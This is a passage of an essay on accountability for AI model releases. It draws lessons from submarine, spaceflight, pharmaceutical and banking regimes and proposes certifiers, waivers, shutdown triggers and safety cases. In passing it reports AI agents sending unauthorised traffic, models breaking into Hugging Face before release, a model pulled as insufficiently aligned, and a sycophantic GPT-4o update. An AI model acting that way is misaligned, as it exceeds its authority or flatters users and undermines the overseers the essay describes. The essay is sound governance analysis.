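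If temperature had been irrelevant, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since the commission looked for a pattern after the accident. But Thiokol's engineers had been asked that night to quantify their concern, and Boisjoly had replied that he couldn't. NASA already had the numbers, because its staff had recovered boosters after successful flights and recorded that they were undamaged.

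## Independent certifiers and named owners

The US Navy, NASA, the European Union and Britain's bank regulators have each tried to make sure that someone who knows about a problem can stop a risky decision or will have to answer for it. The Navy and the EU rely mainly on independent certifiers, who are outside the project's chain of command and can stop a release by refusing to sign. The bank regulators rely on risk owners, who have to answer for the decision, and NASA has tried something in between.

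### SUBSAFE and the loss of Thresher

The American submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, spray shorted the electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice then blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

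The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique and found that 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on the whole submarine were. The inspection was not a gate, because it was done on the understanding that it would not delay the ship.

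The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and resurface. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three independent parts of the Naval Sea Systems Command. Programme managers look after cost and schedule, and must comply with the safety requirements. Technical authorities are engineers who hold a formal warrant for a particular subject. They set the standards, and only they can grant a programme manager a waiver. A separate safety office audits everyone.

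Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, its programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official and attests that the submarine is in satisfactory condition. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved, and the official must discuss any dissent before approving. If NASA had used this procedure in 1986, and the engineers had told a technical authority about the O-rings, its head of space flight could not have launched Challenger without hearing about them.

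The evidence is signed records of welds, tests and waivers. According to Sullivan, there is no basis for certification without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Unlike the invented company's vice-president, the Navy treats a missing result as a reason to refuse. Many of the designers and senior managers also sail on the sea trials, which gives them a personal stake that an AI developer would struggle to copy.

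Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the forty years from then until Sullivan's testimony, it lost one. That was USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and had never received SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about thirteen, and luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

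SUBSAFE's share of the improvement is harder to determine. The earlier period includes the much cruder submarines of the First World War, and the Navy's designs and training changed greatly afterwards. If these changes had already cut losses to one every 20 years by 1963, there would have been about a 40% chance of no more than one loss in the next 40 years even without SUBSAFE. Sullivan says the evidence indicates that SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion. But his office set the programme's technical requirements, and the Navy was still sending Scorpion to sea uncertified five years after the programme began.

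The record also can't show which parts of SUBSAFE work. The safety office became independent only in September 1985. Its audits found discrepancies, and a senior review then found complacency "fostered by past success" and people starting to treat standards as goals. No certified submarine had sunk during those lax years either. A good safety record can therefore continue for some time after a gate begins to weaken, and may contribute to the weakening.

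### NASA's technical authority

NASA was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost the space shuttle Columbia. NASA and the US Navy began comparing their practices in August 2002 and finished an interim report that December. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. The tanks had shed foam on earlier flights too, and managers had come to accept it, much as they had accepted damaged O-rings.

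The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the shuttle programme's safety culture was barely holding together what remained of a once robust system. The board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the ineffective one that the Rogers Commission had described. Warwick reported for Flight International that board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

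The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, and Spaceflight Now reproduces the recommendation. Only the authority would grant waivers of technical standards, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so that a programme could not reclassify a recurring fault as normal. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

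NASA set up such an authority, and SpaceRef reported that the task group checking NASA's preparations to fly again felt the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. But making the authority both independent and expert was difficult. Most of the engineers who understood the shuttle worked at NASA's field centres, and NASA later ran much of the authority through the directors of those centres. The directors did not report to the shuttle programme, but their centres depended on it for work.

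In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not press them, because the crew could shelter on the space station if debris damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that does not prove Griffin was right.

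Scolese and O'Connor were advisers in this case, since their refusal did not stop the launch. The episode still left no accountability gap, because the objections reached the person in charge, he gave his reasons, and everyone would have known whom to question after an accident.

### The Qualified Person

The European Union requires a named expert to certify every batch of medicine before it is sold. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a manufacturer must have the services of at least one such expert, called a Qualified Person, to get a licence. That person normally needs a four-year degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years' practical experience of testing medicines.

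The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires a Qualified Person to sign a certificate stating that every stage of a batch's manufacture complied with good manufacturing practice and with the medicine's marketing authorisation. The certification is then entered in a register, which must stay available to inspectors for at least five years. Until both steps are complete, physical barriers or a computer system must keep the batch out of saleable stock, so a refusal to sign blocks its sale without further action. The manufacturer's chief executive cannot sign instead unless he or she is also a Qualified Person.

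A Qualified Person checks that each batch of a medicine matches what the regulator authorised, but does not decide whether the medicine is safe enough to sell. The regulator has already decided that, and the company that holds the marketing authorisation keeps ultimate responsibility for the product. The Qualified Person cannot certify a batch that fails its registered specifications. If a batch meets them but something unexpected happened during manufacture, the Qualified Person may certify it only after an investigation finds that the effect on quality and safety is negligible. At Cutter, a Qualified Person would have had to make sure that the manufacturing process was still sound before releasing the batch that followed a bad one.

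One person cannot watch an entire supply chain. Annex 16 lists 21 tasks that the Qualified Person must ensure are done but may delegate, including supplier audits and investigations of odd results. Only three others need the Qualified Person's personal attention, including making sure that the certification is in the register. With so many tasks open to delegation, much depends on the further requirement that Qualified Persons have continuing assurance that they can rely on other people's work. Abarca lacked this kind of assurance when he vouched for TSB's supplier.

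The manufacturer pays the Qualified Person, just as Boeing paid the authorized representatives who kept quiet about the 737 MAX. But the directive requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities immediately if it replaces a Qualified Person unexpectedly, so dismissing someone for refusing a batch would probably draw an inspector's attention. Governments may also suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin, which gives them a reason not to sign whatever the employer wants. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these protections work, because the public never hears about refused batches.

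The EU is now replacing the directive. Euronews reports that the European Parliament approved the new rules on 25 November 2026 (*European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026). Sidley expects a 24-month transition for many provisions (*EU Pharma Package*, 2026). The new directive keeps the role and moves the required qualifications to an annex without easing them much (*EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*).

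### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" was protecting senior bankers from enforcement. HSF Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* traces the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect in 2016, to that complaint.

A bank chooses its own senior managers, but a regulator has to approve them before they start, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the parts of the business they answer for, and the bank keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can punish the manager, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Managers can stop a launch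 only if the bank's own rules allow it, because the regime does not give them a veto.

One objection to making a single person responsible is that the person will become a scapegoat. The reasonable steps test gives some protection, because a manager who checked carefully and was unlucky has done nothing punishable. It also encourages managers to collect paperwork that shows how careful they were. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a number of firms are revisiting their frameworks for reasonable steps. Such a framework can improve supervision, or it can mainly help with the legal defence after something goes wrong.

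Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* cites figures obtained from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) showing 64 investigations, more than half of them still open, and one enforcement action. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies that case as the 2018 fine of about £642,000 on Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, who had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a colleague. The FCA separately counted 34 investigations involving a senior manager, and noted that most of the firms covered had joined the regime only in December 2019. HSF Kramer (2024) found that since 2022 the FCA had acted in two senior managers' cases and closed 28 without action. The FCA's figures exclude the fine on Abarca, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) imposed.

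A low enforcement rate could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators find it hard to use. Regulators and regulated firms mostly think it works. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) says it is widely regarded as having made firms safer and sounder, and the FCA (2025) reported general agreement among respondents that the regime was meeting its objectives. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) also found support for direct accountability, along with complaints about unnecessary costs. But a firm may well approve of a regime that seldom punishes its managers, and these opinions don't show how the same banks would have behaved without it.

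The regime makes it much easier to trace a failure to a person, but it does less to make that person bear the harm, as Abarca's small fine showed. If the regime changes behaviour, that is probably mainly because managers fear an investigation and damage to their careers.

In October 2026, the regulators proposed loosening the regime to save firms about £2 billion over ten years. Firms would only have to notify regulators of some appointments that now need approval, including the head of internal audit and the chair of the board's risk committee, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026). Chief executives would still need approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026), which gives 30 June 2027 as the target for final rules. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) notes that the notified managers would keep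 their duty of responsibility. Firms would no longer have to send regulators revised statements of responsibilities, but would have to keep them up to date internally.

According to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms* (2026), the regulators recognise that a lighter regime may increase risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. The choice of roles is also a little odd, because it removes outside approval for several people whose job is to check on the chief executive.

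| | SUBSAFE technical authority | NASA technical authority | Qualified Person | Senior manager at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the role | Naval Sea Systems Command, by warrant | NASA's leadership | The manufacturer, from people with the legal qualifications | The bank, with a regulator's approval |
| What the role approves or signs | Standards, waivers and agreement to certification | Waivers and a view on launch readiness | A certificate for each batch | A statement of responsibilities |
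| What a refusal does | Stops certification until the problem is resolved | Sends the dispute upwards | Keeps the batch in quarantine | Depends on the bank's rules |
| Who can overrule it | Nobody during certification | The administrator | Nobody without the qualifications | The chief executive or the board |
| Personal risk | Answers for technical decisions | Mainly career and reputation | Suspension and disciplinary action | Fines and bans |

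### The three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI developers adopt a structure common in banking. The first line consists of managers and research teams, who own the risks they create. The second consists of risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are working.

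In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that auditors could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and provide a contact for whistleblowers. Such auditors could have helped OpenAI's directors when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. Schuett also cautions that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practices.

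Auditors normally judge whether a process works and do not approve each release. TSB had all three lines of defence, and its IT migration went ahead anyway. The Navy combines audits with a veto, and an AI developer probably needs both.

### A release structure for an AI developer

An AI developer could combine these designs by giving each release one risk owner and one independent certifier. The risk owner would be a senior executive, named before testing starts, who approves the release and accepts its residual risk. Giving both duties to one person prevents someone from approving a launch that another person must answer for. The risk owner would have to control the launch date and have the money to pay for a delay. If the chief executive insisted on a date against the risk owner's advice, the chief executive would become the named risk owner, and this rule is the main protection against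 scapegoating.

The board would appoint the certifier for a single term of perhaps four years, with a salary that didn't depend on launches or the company's share price. Unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the certifier would then not depend on the chief executive for reappointment. A certifier who works beside the same people every day may still come to share their optimism, so internal auditors should check a sample of the certifier's decisions, including approvals of releases that went well.

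Like a Qualified Person, the certifier would sign a statement of fact. It would confirm that the developer is releasing the version the assessors tested, that the assessors finished the required tests, and that the results met a criterion set beforehand. It would also include every objection in the objector's own words. It would not claim that the model is safe, because nobody could certify that without a specification.

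This narrow statement helps with the shortage of experts. Few people can judge how dangerous a new model's hacking ability is, and many of them work for the developer or its competitors, but far more people can check whether a test took place. But a certifier could correctly confirm that every test was done even if the tests were useless. Someone outside the project would therefore have to approve the choice of tests, as the Navy's technical authorities approve standards, and the developer would need experts for this. Even the Navy has found them hard to keep. It hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 but gained only 300 overall, and Sullivan was still worried about having enough.

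If the certifier refused to sign, the risk owner could finish the tests, fix the model or ask the board for a waiver. The chief executive could argue for the waiver but not grant it. Directors would hear the certifier and any dissenting assessors in person, so that nobody could soften the warning before it reached them. Those who voted for the waiver would sign it and share responsibility for the residual risk with the risk owner. The board could grant waivers because waiting sometimes does more harm than going ahead, as the officials who licensed the polio vaccine had reason to believe. An absolute veto would be simpler but would rule out such exceptions.

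Silence would never count as approval, so a missing signature or an unfinished test would hold the release. The software that serves models to customers would not run a version without a certificate, and an engineer could disable this lock only deliberately. OpenAI's ban on "filibustering" addresses a real problem, but it would be better to give the certifier a deadline, perhaps three working days after the last result, and send the dispute to the board if the certifier missed it. The same rules should cover internal deployment and tests of dangerous abilities, since the models that broke into Hugging Face did so before any decision on their release.

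### The hurried release under this structure

The invented company would face the conflict on the first day, when its vice-president, as risk owner, would have a twenty-day test plan and a launch date ten days away. She could move the launch date herself. If the chief executive refused to allow it, he would become the risk owner on record, which might make him more willing to delay the launch.

Suppose they both hoped for the best and left the date unchanged. On day ten, the head of evaluations submits the same report as before. The certifier cannot sign because the expert tests are missing. The software will not release the model without a certificate, so the release is blocked even if the vice-president misses the line about the expert round.

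She could then wait ten more days, which would be worth the cost on the figures in the worked example. She could also ask the certifier to approve a limited preview for vetted customers, which would need fewer tests because fewer people could misuse the model. Or she and the chief executive could ask the board for a waiver.

At the board meeting, the certifier explains what is missing and the head of evaluations describes what her experts might find. The chief executive argues that a competitor is about to launch. Some directors will probably be reluctant to sign a waiver that describes the danger so plainly. If they sign anyway and criminals attack the hospital six weeks later, the harm is the same as before, but there is a signed record of who accepted the risk and why.

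If the board refuses, the experts begin their tests. They might still miss a serious flaw, and the hospital might lose its four days even though everyone had done their job. The vice-president would have to explain the decision, but she could show that she had taken reasonable steps, and punishing her for bad luck would be unfair.

The structure would waste money if the developer applied it to every release. Most minor releases are probably too safe to justify a ten-day delay, so the developer would need shorter lists of tests for them. Staff in a hurry would then have a reason to label a major release as minor, so the certifier should also have to approve the category.

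### When the chief executive can dismiss both

A determined chief executive might replace the people who refuse. The vice-president is easier to replace because she is an ordinary executive. But dismissing her would leave the release without a risk owner, and her successor would have to sign a new acceptance of the risk with her objections attached. The chief executive may soon find someone willing to sign, but that person could not claim ignorance of them.

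Only the board could dismiss the certifier. The company could also copy the rule for Qualified Persons by promising to tell an outside body immediately if a certifier left unexpectedly. To remove the temptation to dismiss a certifier just before a launch, it could freeze pending releases until a successor had reviewed the evidence from the beginning.

These protections depend on a board that can stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned within a week after most employees threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who removed him then left the board. A certifier at such a company would also need the support of someone outside it whom the chief executive could not replace.

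## Decision records, waivers and conditions on release

If the invented company's board grants a waiver, the directors' signatures show who accepted the risk but don't limit it. The model may keep running long after those directors have moved to other jobs, so the company has to write down what the waiver covers and when it expires, and build those limits into the software that serves the model.

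### A completed record

Suppose the company's rules require the expert tests even before a limited preview. The board refuses to waive them for a public launch, but allows a preview for 200 vetted customers while the experts test the model. The record might look like this, with invented names, dates and figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.2, build 0309, with the standard safety filter switched on |
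| Missing evidence | The ten-day expert attack, due to run from 10 to 19 March. The automated tests finished on 8 March with no score over the limit. |
| Pass criterion | The experts succeed in no more than 2 of 20 attempted break-ins. Set on 12 January. |
| Objection | Rita Solberg, head of evaluations: "Automated tests don't show whether the model can carry a break-in through to the end. The last model passed them too, and the experts found a problem on the sixth day." |
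| Written answer | Anne Barlow, vice-president: "I agree that the scores don't settle this. I'm going ahead because we have checked who these customers are and can cut them off within an hour. I won't widen access before the experts report." |
| Residual risk | A 5% chance that the model can give serious help with a break-in. Harm in a preview of this size could reach $200 million, so the expected harm is at most $10 million. Solberg's team made the estimate and has low confidence in it. |
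| Risk owner | Anne Barlow, who accepted the risk on 9 March |
| Waiver | Granted on 9 March by the five directors who signed below; one director voted against |
| User limit | 200 organisations, through the company's own servers. No resale and no release of weights. |
| Expiry date | Noon on 24 March, when the servers stop answering requests |
| Trigger for withdrawal | One confirmed break-in carried out with the model's help, or a third success by the experts. The engineer on duty then shuts down the preview within an hour and needs nobody's permission. |
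| Test of the shutdown | Staff practised it on 6 March. It took 14 minutes. |
| Outcome | Blank until 24 March, when Barlow must fill it in |

Both conditions in the trigger are measurable, so Barlow doesn't have to decide during a crisis whether some misuse is "serious". The second condition also lets the company act before the experts have written their report. If a third attempt succeeds on the fourth day, the preview ends that day.

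In answering Solberg, Barlow concedes the point about the automated tests and relies instead on limiting the harm. Claiming to have resolved the objection would have been less honest and less useful to an investigator.

The practice shutdown is there because people often overestimate their ability to stop something. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

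OpenAI has set itself measurable limits of this kind for training and evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could continue for an hour, which is longer than the 45 minutes in which Knight Capital lost $460 million. Carrying out a decision to stop takes much less time than reaching one. In November, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

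The company must also prevent anyone from editing the decision record after an accident to make it look better. The record needs to be kept in "write-once" storage, which nobody can edit later. OpenAI recommends this for transcripts of what AI agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Barlow could still add a correction, with its own date.

### Waivers and their expiry

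If the company had given the same 200 customers access without telling the board, the risk on the first day would have been the same. The waiver differs from a silent bypass because the company admitted that the requirement applies, told the board what was missing while the board could still refuse, and received permission that expires.

Without an expiry date, a temporary permission tends to become permanent, because it continues until somebody decides to end it. The preview might grow from 200 customers to 2,000 by the summer, while the experts move on to testing the next model. With an expiry date, the preview ends unless somebody renews it. Renewal should require new evidence, or it will become a formality.

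Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same rule for AI agents, which keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has left. They propose giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down old ones. A company selling control tools commissioned the survey, and the researchers treat its figures as rough.

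The person who signs a waiver should be above the project, because anyone inside it would be deciding whether to miss their own deadline. At NASA, Mulloy six times waived a launch constraint that he had placed on the shuttle's boosters, and nothing required his superiors to consider whether he had waived it too often.

Repeated waivers can persuade people that a rule is unnecessary, even though a run of successes is weak evidence. Suppose each launch under a waiver has a 5% chance of disaster. The chance of six safe launches in a row is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the risk were only 1%, the chance would be 94%. Six safe launches are likely in either case, so they barely help to show whether the rule is needed. At a 5% risk, at least one disaster becomes more likely than not by the fourteenth launch.

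Managers also start to plan around waivers they expect. If the board has waived the expert tests for three launches, the chief executive will probably set the fourth date without leaving time for them. Each waiver should therefore state how many times the company has already waived the same requirement. For example, after two waivers the board could be required to either enforce the rule or change it openly. Changing it may be right, since some tests cost a lot and find nothing, but the board would have to give that as its reason.

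### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a developer first gives a model to a small group and widens access only if the results are good enough. Rollback means returning users to the previous version. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe a continuing process in which developers reassess the risk after adding safeguards, and halt or recall a model if the risk is still too high. They note that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about public releases. For Astra, OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company.

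A preview can reveal common faults, but the developer needs larger stages to find rarer ones. Suppose the 200 customers hold 30,000 conversations in two weeks and none goes badly wrong. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 1 in 10,000. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, as many as 50,000 conversations could still go badly wrong every week.

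The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the preview's users resemble later users and that staff will recognise failures. Vetted customers are probably much less inclined to attack hospitals than the general public, so a preview with little misuse is poor evidence about misuse after wider release. Users in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update liked it, which made the sycophancy look like a success.

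Rollback works only if the developer keeps the old version ready to run and customers' products still work with it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Even a perfect rollback only prevents further harm. If intruders have already copied the hospital's records, withdrawing the model won't undo the theft.

Both methods fail once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer cannot limit the number of users or make copies expire, and a withdrawal trigger could at most remove the official download. The record's entries for user limit, expiry date and shutdown would describe powers the developer no longer had. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a carmaker that cannot recall its cars, and argue that such a carmaker was not in control when it shipped them.

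The developer can still stage the decision by running the model on its own servers first and releasing the weights later. But testing the hosted version isn't enough, because people can alter the weights once they are published. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for making a model "unlearn" a dangerous ability suppress it in most situations, but that determined users can restore it through further training. The experts would therefore have to attack the model after modifying it as an adversary might. A temporary waiver for a missing test also makes little sense, because it would in practice be permanent once the weights were published. Developers can still publish weights, but this is a reason to finish the tests first.

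### Safety cases

A decision record shows that evidence is missing but not how much depended on it. A safety case can show how much did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which draws partly on Clymer and colleagues (2024), proposed that AI developers adopt this method, already used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The developer writes it, and an independent party reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. The system counts as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before Challenger.

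Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope specifies the system, its safeguards, its users and any assumptions. The objective is the level of safety the developer claims to have reached. The arguments break this claim into smaller ones, and the evidence, such as test results, supports each of them.

For the invented company, the main claim would be that the preview is safe enough. Either of two smaller claims could support it. One is that the model can't give serious help with a break-in, and the other is that staff would notice such misuse and stop it within an hour. The first depends on expert tests that haven't happened, so the whole case rests on the second. The evidence for the second is the practice shutdown, which took 14 minutes from when somebody gave the order. Nobody has tested whether staff would notice a break-in at all, and the completed record didn't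 make that obvious.

In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the objective as less than a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Observation can't establish this directly, because by the rule of thumb above it would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. The number has to come from an argument, for example that the model lacks the abilities a mass killing would require, and any mistake in that argument matters more than the precision of the tests. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case built on this sketch would be sound.

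The sketch also sets a useful condition for when the case expires. It includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and the developer must prepare a new case once the real improvements exceed that buffer.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. In established industries, they write, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Most AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. The safety of an aircraft engine, by comparison, depends on decisions made throughout its development, not just on its test results.

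They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published framework, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", meaning documents that only confirm a decision already made. If AI developers leave out the techniques that made safety cases work in other fields, they can't cite success in those fields as a reason to use safety cases.

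This last point is hard to answer, though the success of safety cases elsewhere is also uncertain. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, while noting that most practitioners think they do. The complaint about deployment is fair about emphasis, because Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, although their critics accept that they also mention updating a case throughout a system's life.

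Following the older method more faithfully might not be enough, either. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually consider harm from the intended use of a system in the conditions for which they designed it. A developer who did the same could leave out an attack in which someone uses a language model to break into a hospital. Ziosi and colleagues add that safety cases suit mature systems and are less useful when the risks are numerous or hard to model, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety.

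In September 2026, OpenAI took up the idea in its guidelines for training runs, though it wanted to require only structured documentation, with full safety cases as an aim. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. They answer part of the York group's objection, because developers must justify a model while still training it, but someone would have to connect that justification to the later decision to release.

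IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the documentation, and that each should be able to veto the run. Such a veto is a stronger power over training than the Preparedness Framework gives the Safety Advisory Group over releases. Research heads are among both the reviewers and the people accountable for the run, so some may review their own projects.

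In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too. He doubted that following every item would be an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying its outside assessors' first work would complement those cases.

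### "Who Can Say No?"

Even an excellent safety case can leave nobody with the power to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues address this problem in their October 2026 preprint, arguing that organisations delegate control step by step until nobody is in a position to refuse. They propose three measures.

The first is to attach a named person to every consequential decision, including earlier ones such as which incidents to classify as minor. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. The challengers' names would stay with a supervisor, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

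That supervisor is the second measure, an independent team inside each developer with an employee's access and the authority to stop certain actions. These might include starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside an isolated environment. Developers would pay for the teams through a common fund, so that none could cut off its own supervisor's funding. Under this proposal, an evaluator who has access but can't stop anything is considered an auditor.

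The third measure is a pair of published times for each new generation of models. One is how long the developer took to build it, from the start of training until it was ready for release. The other is how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had fixed in advance. Neither shows whether a model is safe, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. The underlying concern is "review debt", which builds up when a developer begins the next step before it has dealt with important questions about the last one.

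Suppose the invented company produces a new version every 15 days, and its only assessment team needs 20 days to check each one. After six versions, 90 days have passed and the team has received 120 days of work, so it is a month behind. The company might not notice the delay if it checked only whether the team eventually finished each review. In OpenAI's case, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

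### Is publication a useful first step?

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that each developer name who holds each power, keep decision records, and publish its two times and a rule for what it must finish checking before the next step. The supervisor would gain the power to stop a release later, first by contract and eventually by law. They argue that a developer can publish this information even if no others do, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do.

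Publishing the approver's name and the date of approval would plausibly help. Anthropic had published its pledge to pause, so outsiders noticed when it dropped the pledge. The hospital would also know whom to question. Staff would know who had approved the release and when, so they could fairly easily contradict a false name or date.

Numbers are harder to check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders couldn't verify OpenAI's published figures for how well successive models predict text, because the figures came from the company's internal code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that such figures are difficult to compare between developers. The two times would have the same weakness. A company could start the building clock late, or define a review so narrowly that it finishes early. Rosenbacke and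 colleagues expect developers to game both times and want the supervisor to keep the times, but their plan calls for publication before a supervisor exists.

Publishing documents doesn't ensure that a company is careful. Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports and still thought the company wasn't careful enough, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

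The authors support their proposal with fifty older mechanisms, from referees to product recalls, and say that nearly all of these began as a single rule. They chose the examples themselves and call the list illustrative, so it can't show how many other single rules never developed into such mechanisms. Three of the authors also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may have an interest in the proposal's adoption.

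Publication is therefore a useful first step mainly when it commits a particular person to something before the release. Publishing Barlow's name, the expiry date and the trigger would do that. Publishing a pair of times calculated by the developer would also be useful, but mainly because it would prompt questions, which the developer could decline to answer.

### Paperwork without consequences

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record alone makes a decision explainable but does not make anyone accountable for it. They write that if nothing can follow from the record, "the name is decoration". The consequence does not have to be a punishment. In the invented company, the servers stop responding to requests at noon on 24 March whether or not anyone is to blame.

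Auditors can test whether a company takes its decision records seriously by counting the decisions that changed after someone objected. If fifty records each contain an objection and a reply, but no release was delayed or altered, either the objections were all wrong or the replies were a formality. Managers could inflate the count by inviting trivial objections and accepting them, so auditors would also have to read a sample of the records.

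Lawyers can also make a record useless. Barlow's entry gives a 5% chance that the model can seriously help with a break-in. A cautious lawyer might replace it with "The model may present cybersecurity risks, which we continue to monitor." No event could prove that sentence wrong, and it would give the directors nothing to weigh. But the lawyer's concern is reasonable. After an attack, somebody would read the 5% aloud in court, so a record that discourages approvers from skipping tests also makes it riskier to be candid.

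Rosenbacke and colleagues would deal with this by judging the decision rather than the outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the approver had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. By that standard, Barlow's 5% would count in her favour, and the lawyer's sentence would count against whoever signed it. But a company has to write its records before it knows whether a future court or board will apply that standard.

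Too much personal exposure can also distort decisions. The paper compares this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. An approver might likewise insist on every test in the standard plan, because nobody could criticise her for that, but refuse time for an unusual test her experts thought more important. OpenAI's proposal to include safety cases in performance reviews has a similar risk. It gives the people who lead a training run a personal reason to take the safety case seriously, but if their managers reward persuasive documents, they will probably get better at writing persuasively.

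## What laws, courts and outside assessors add

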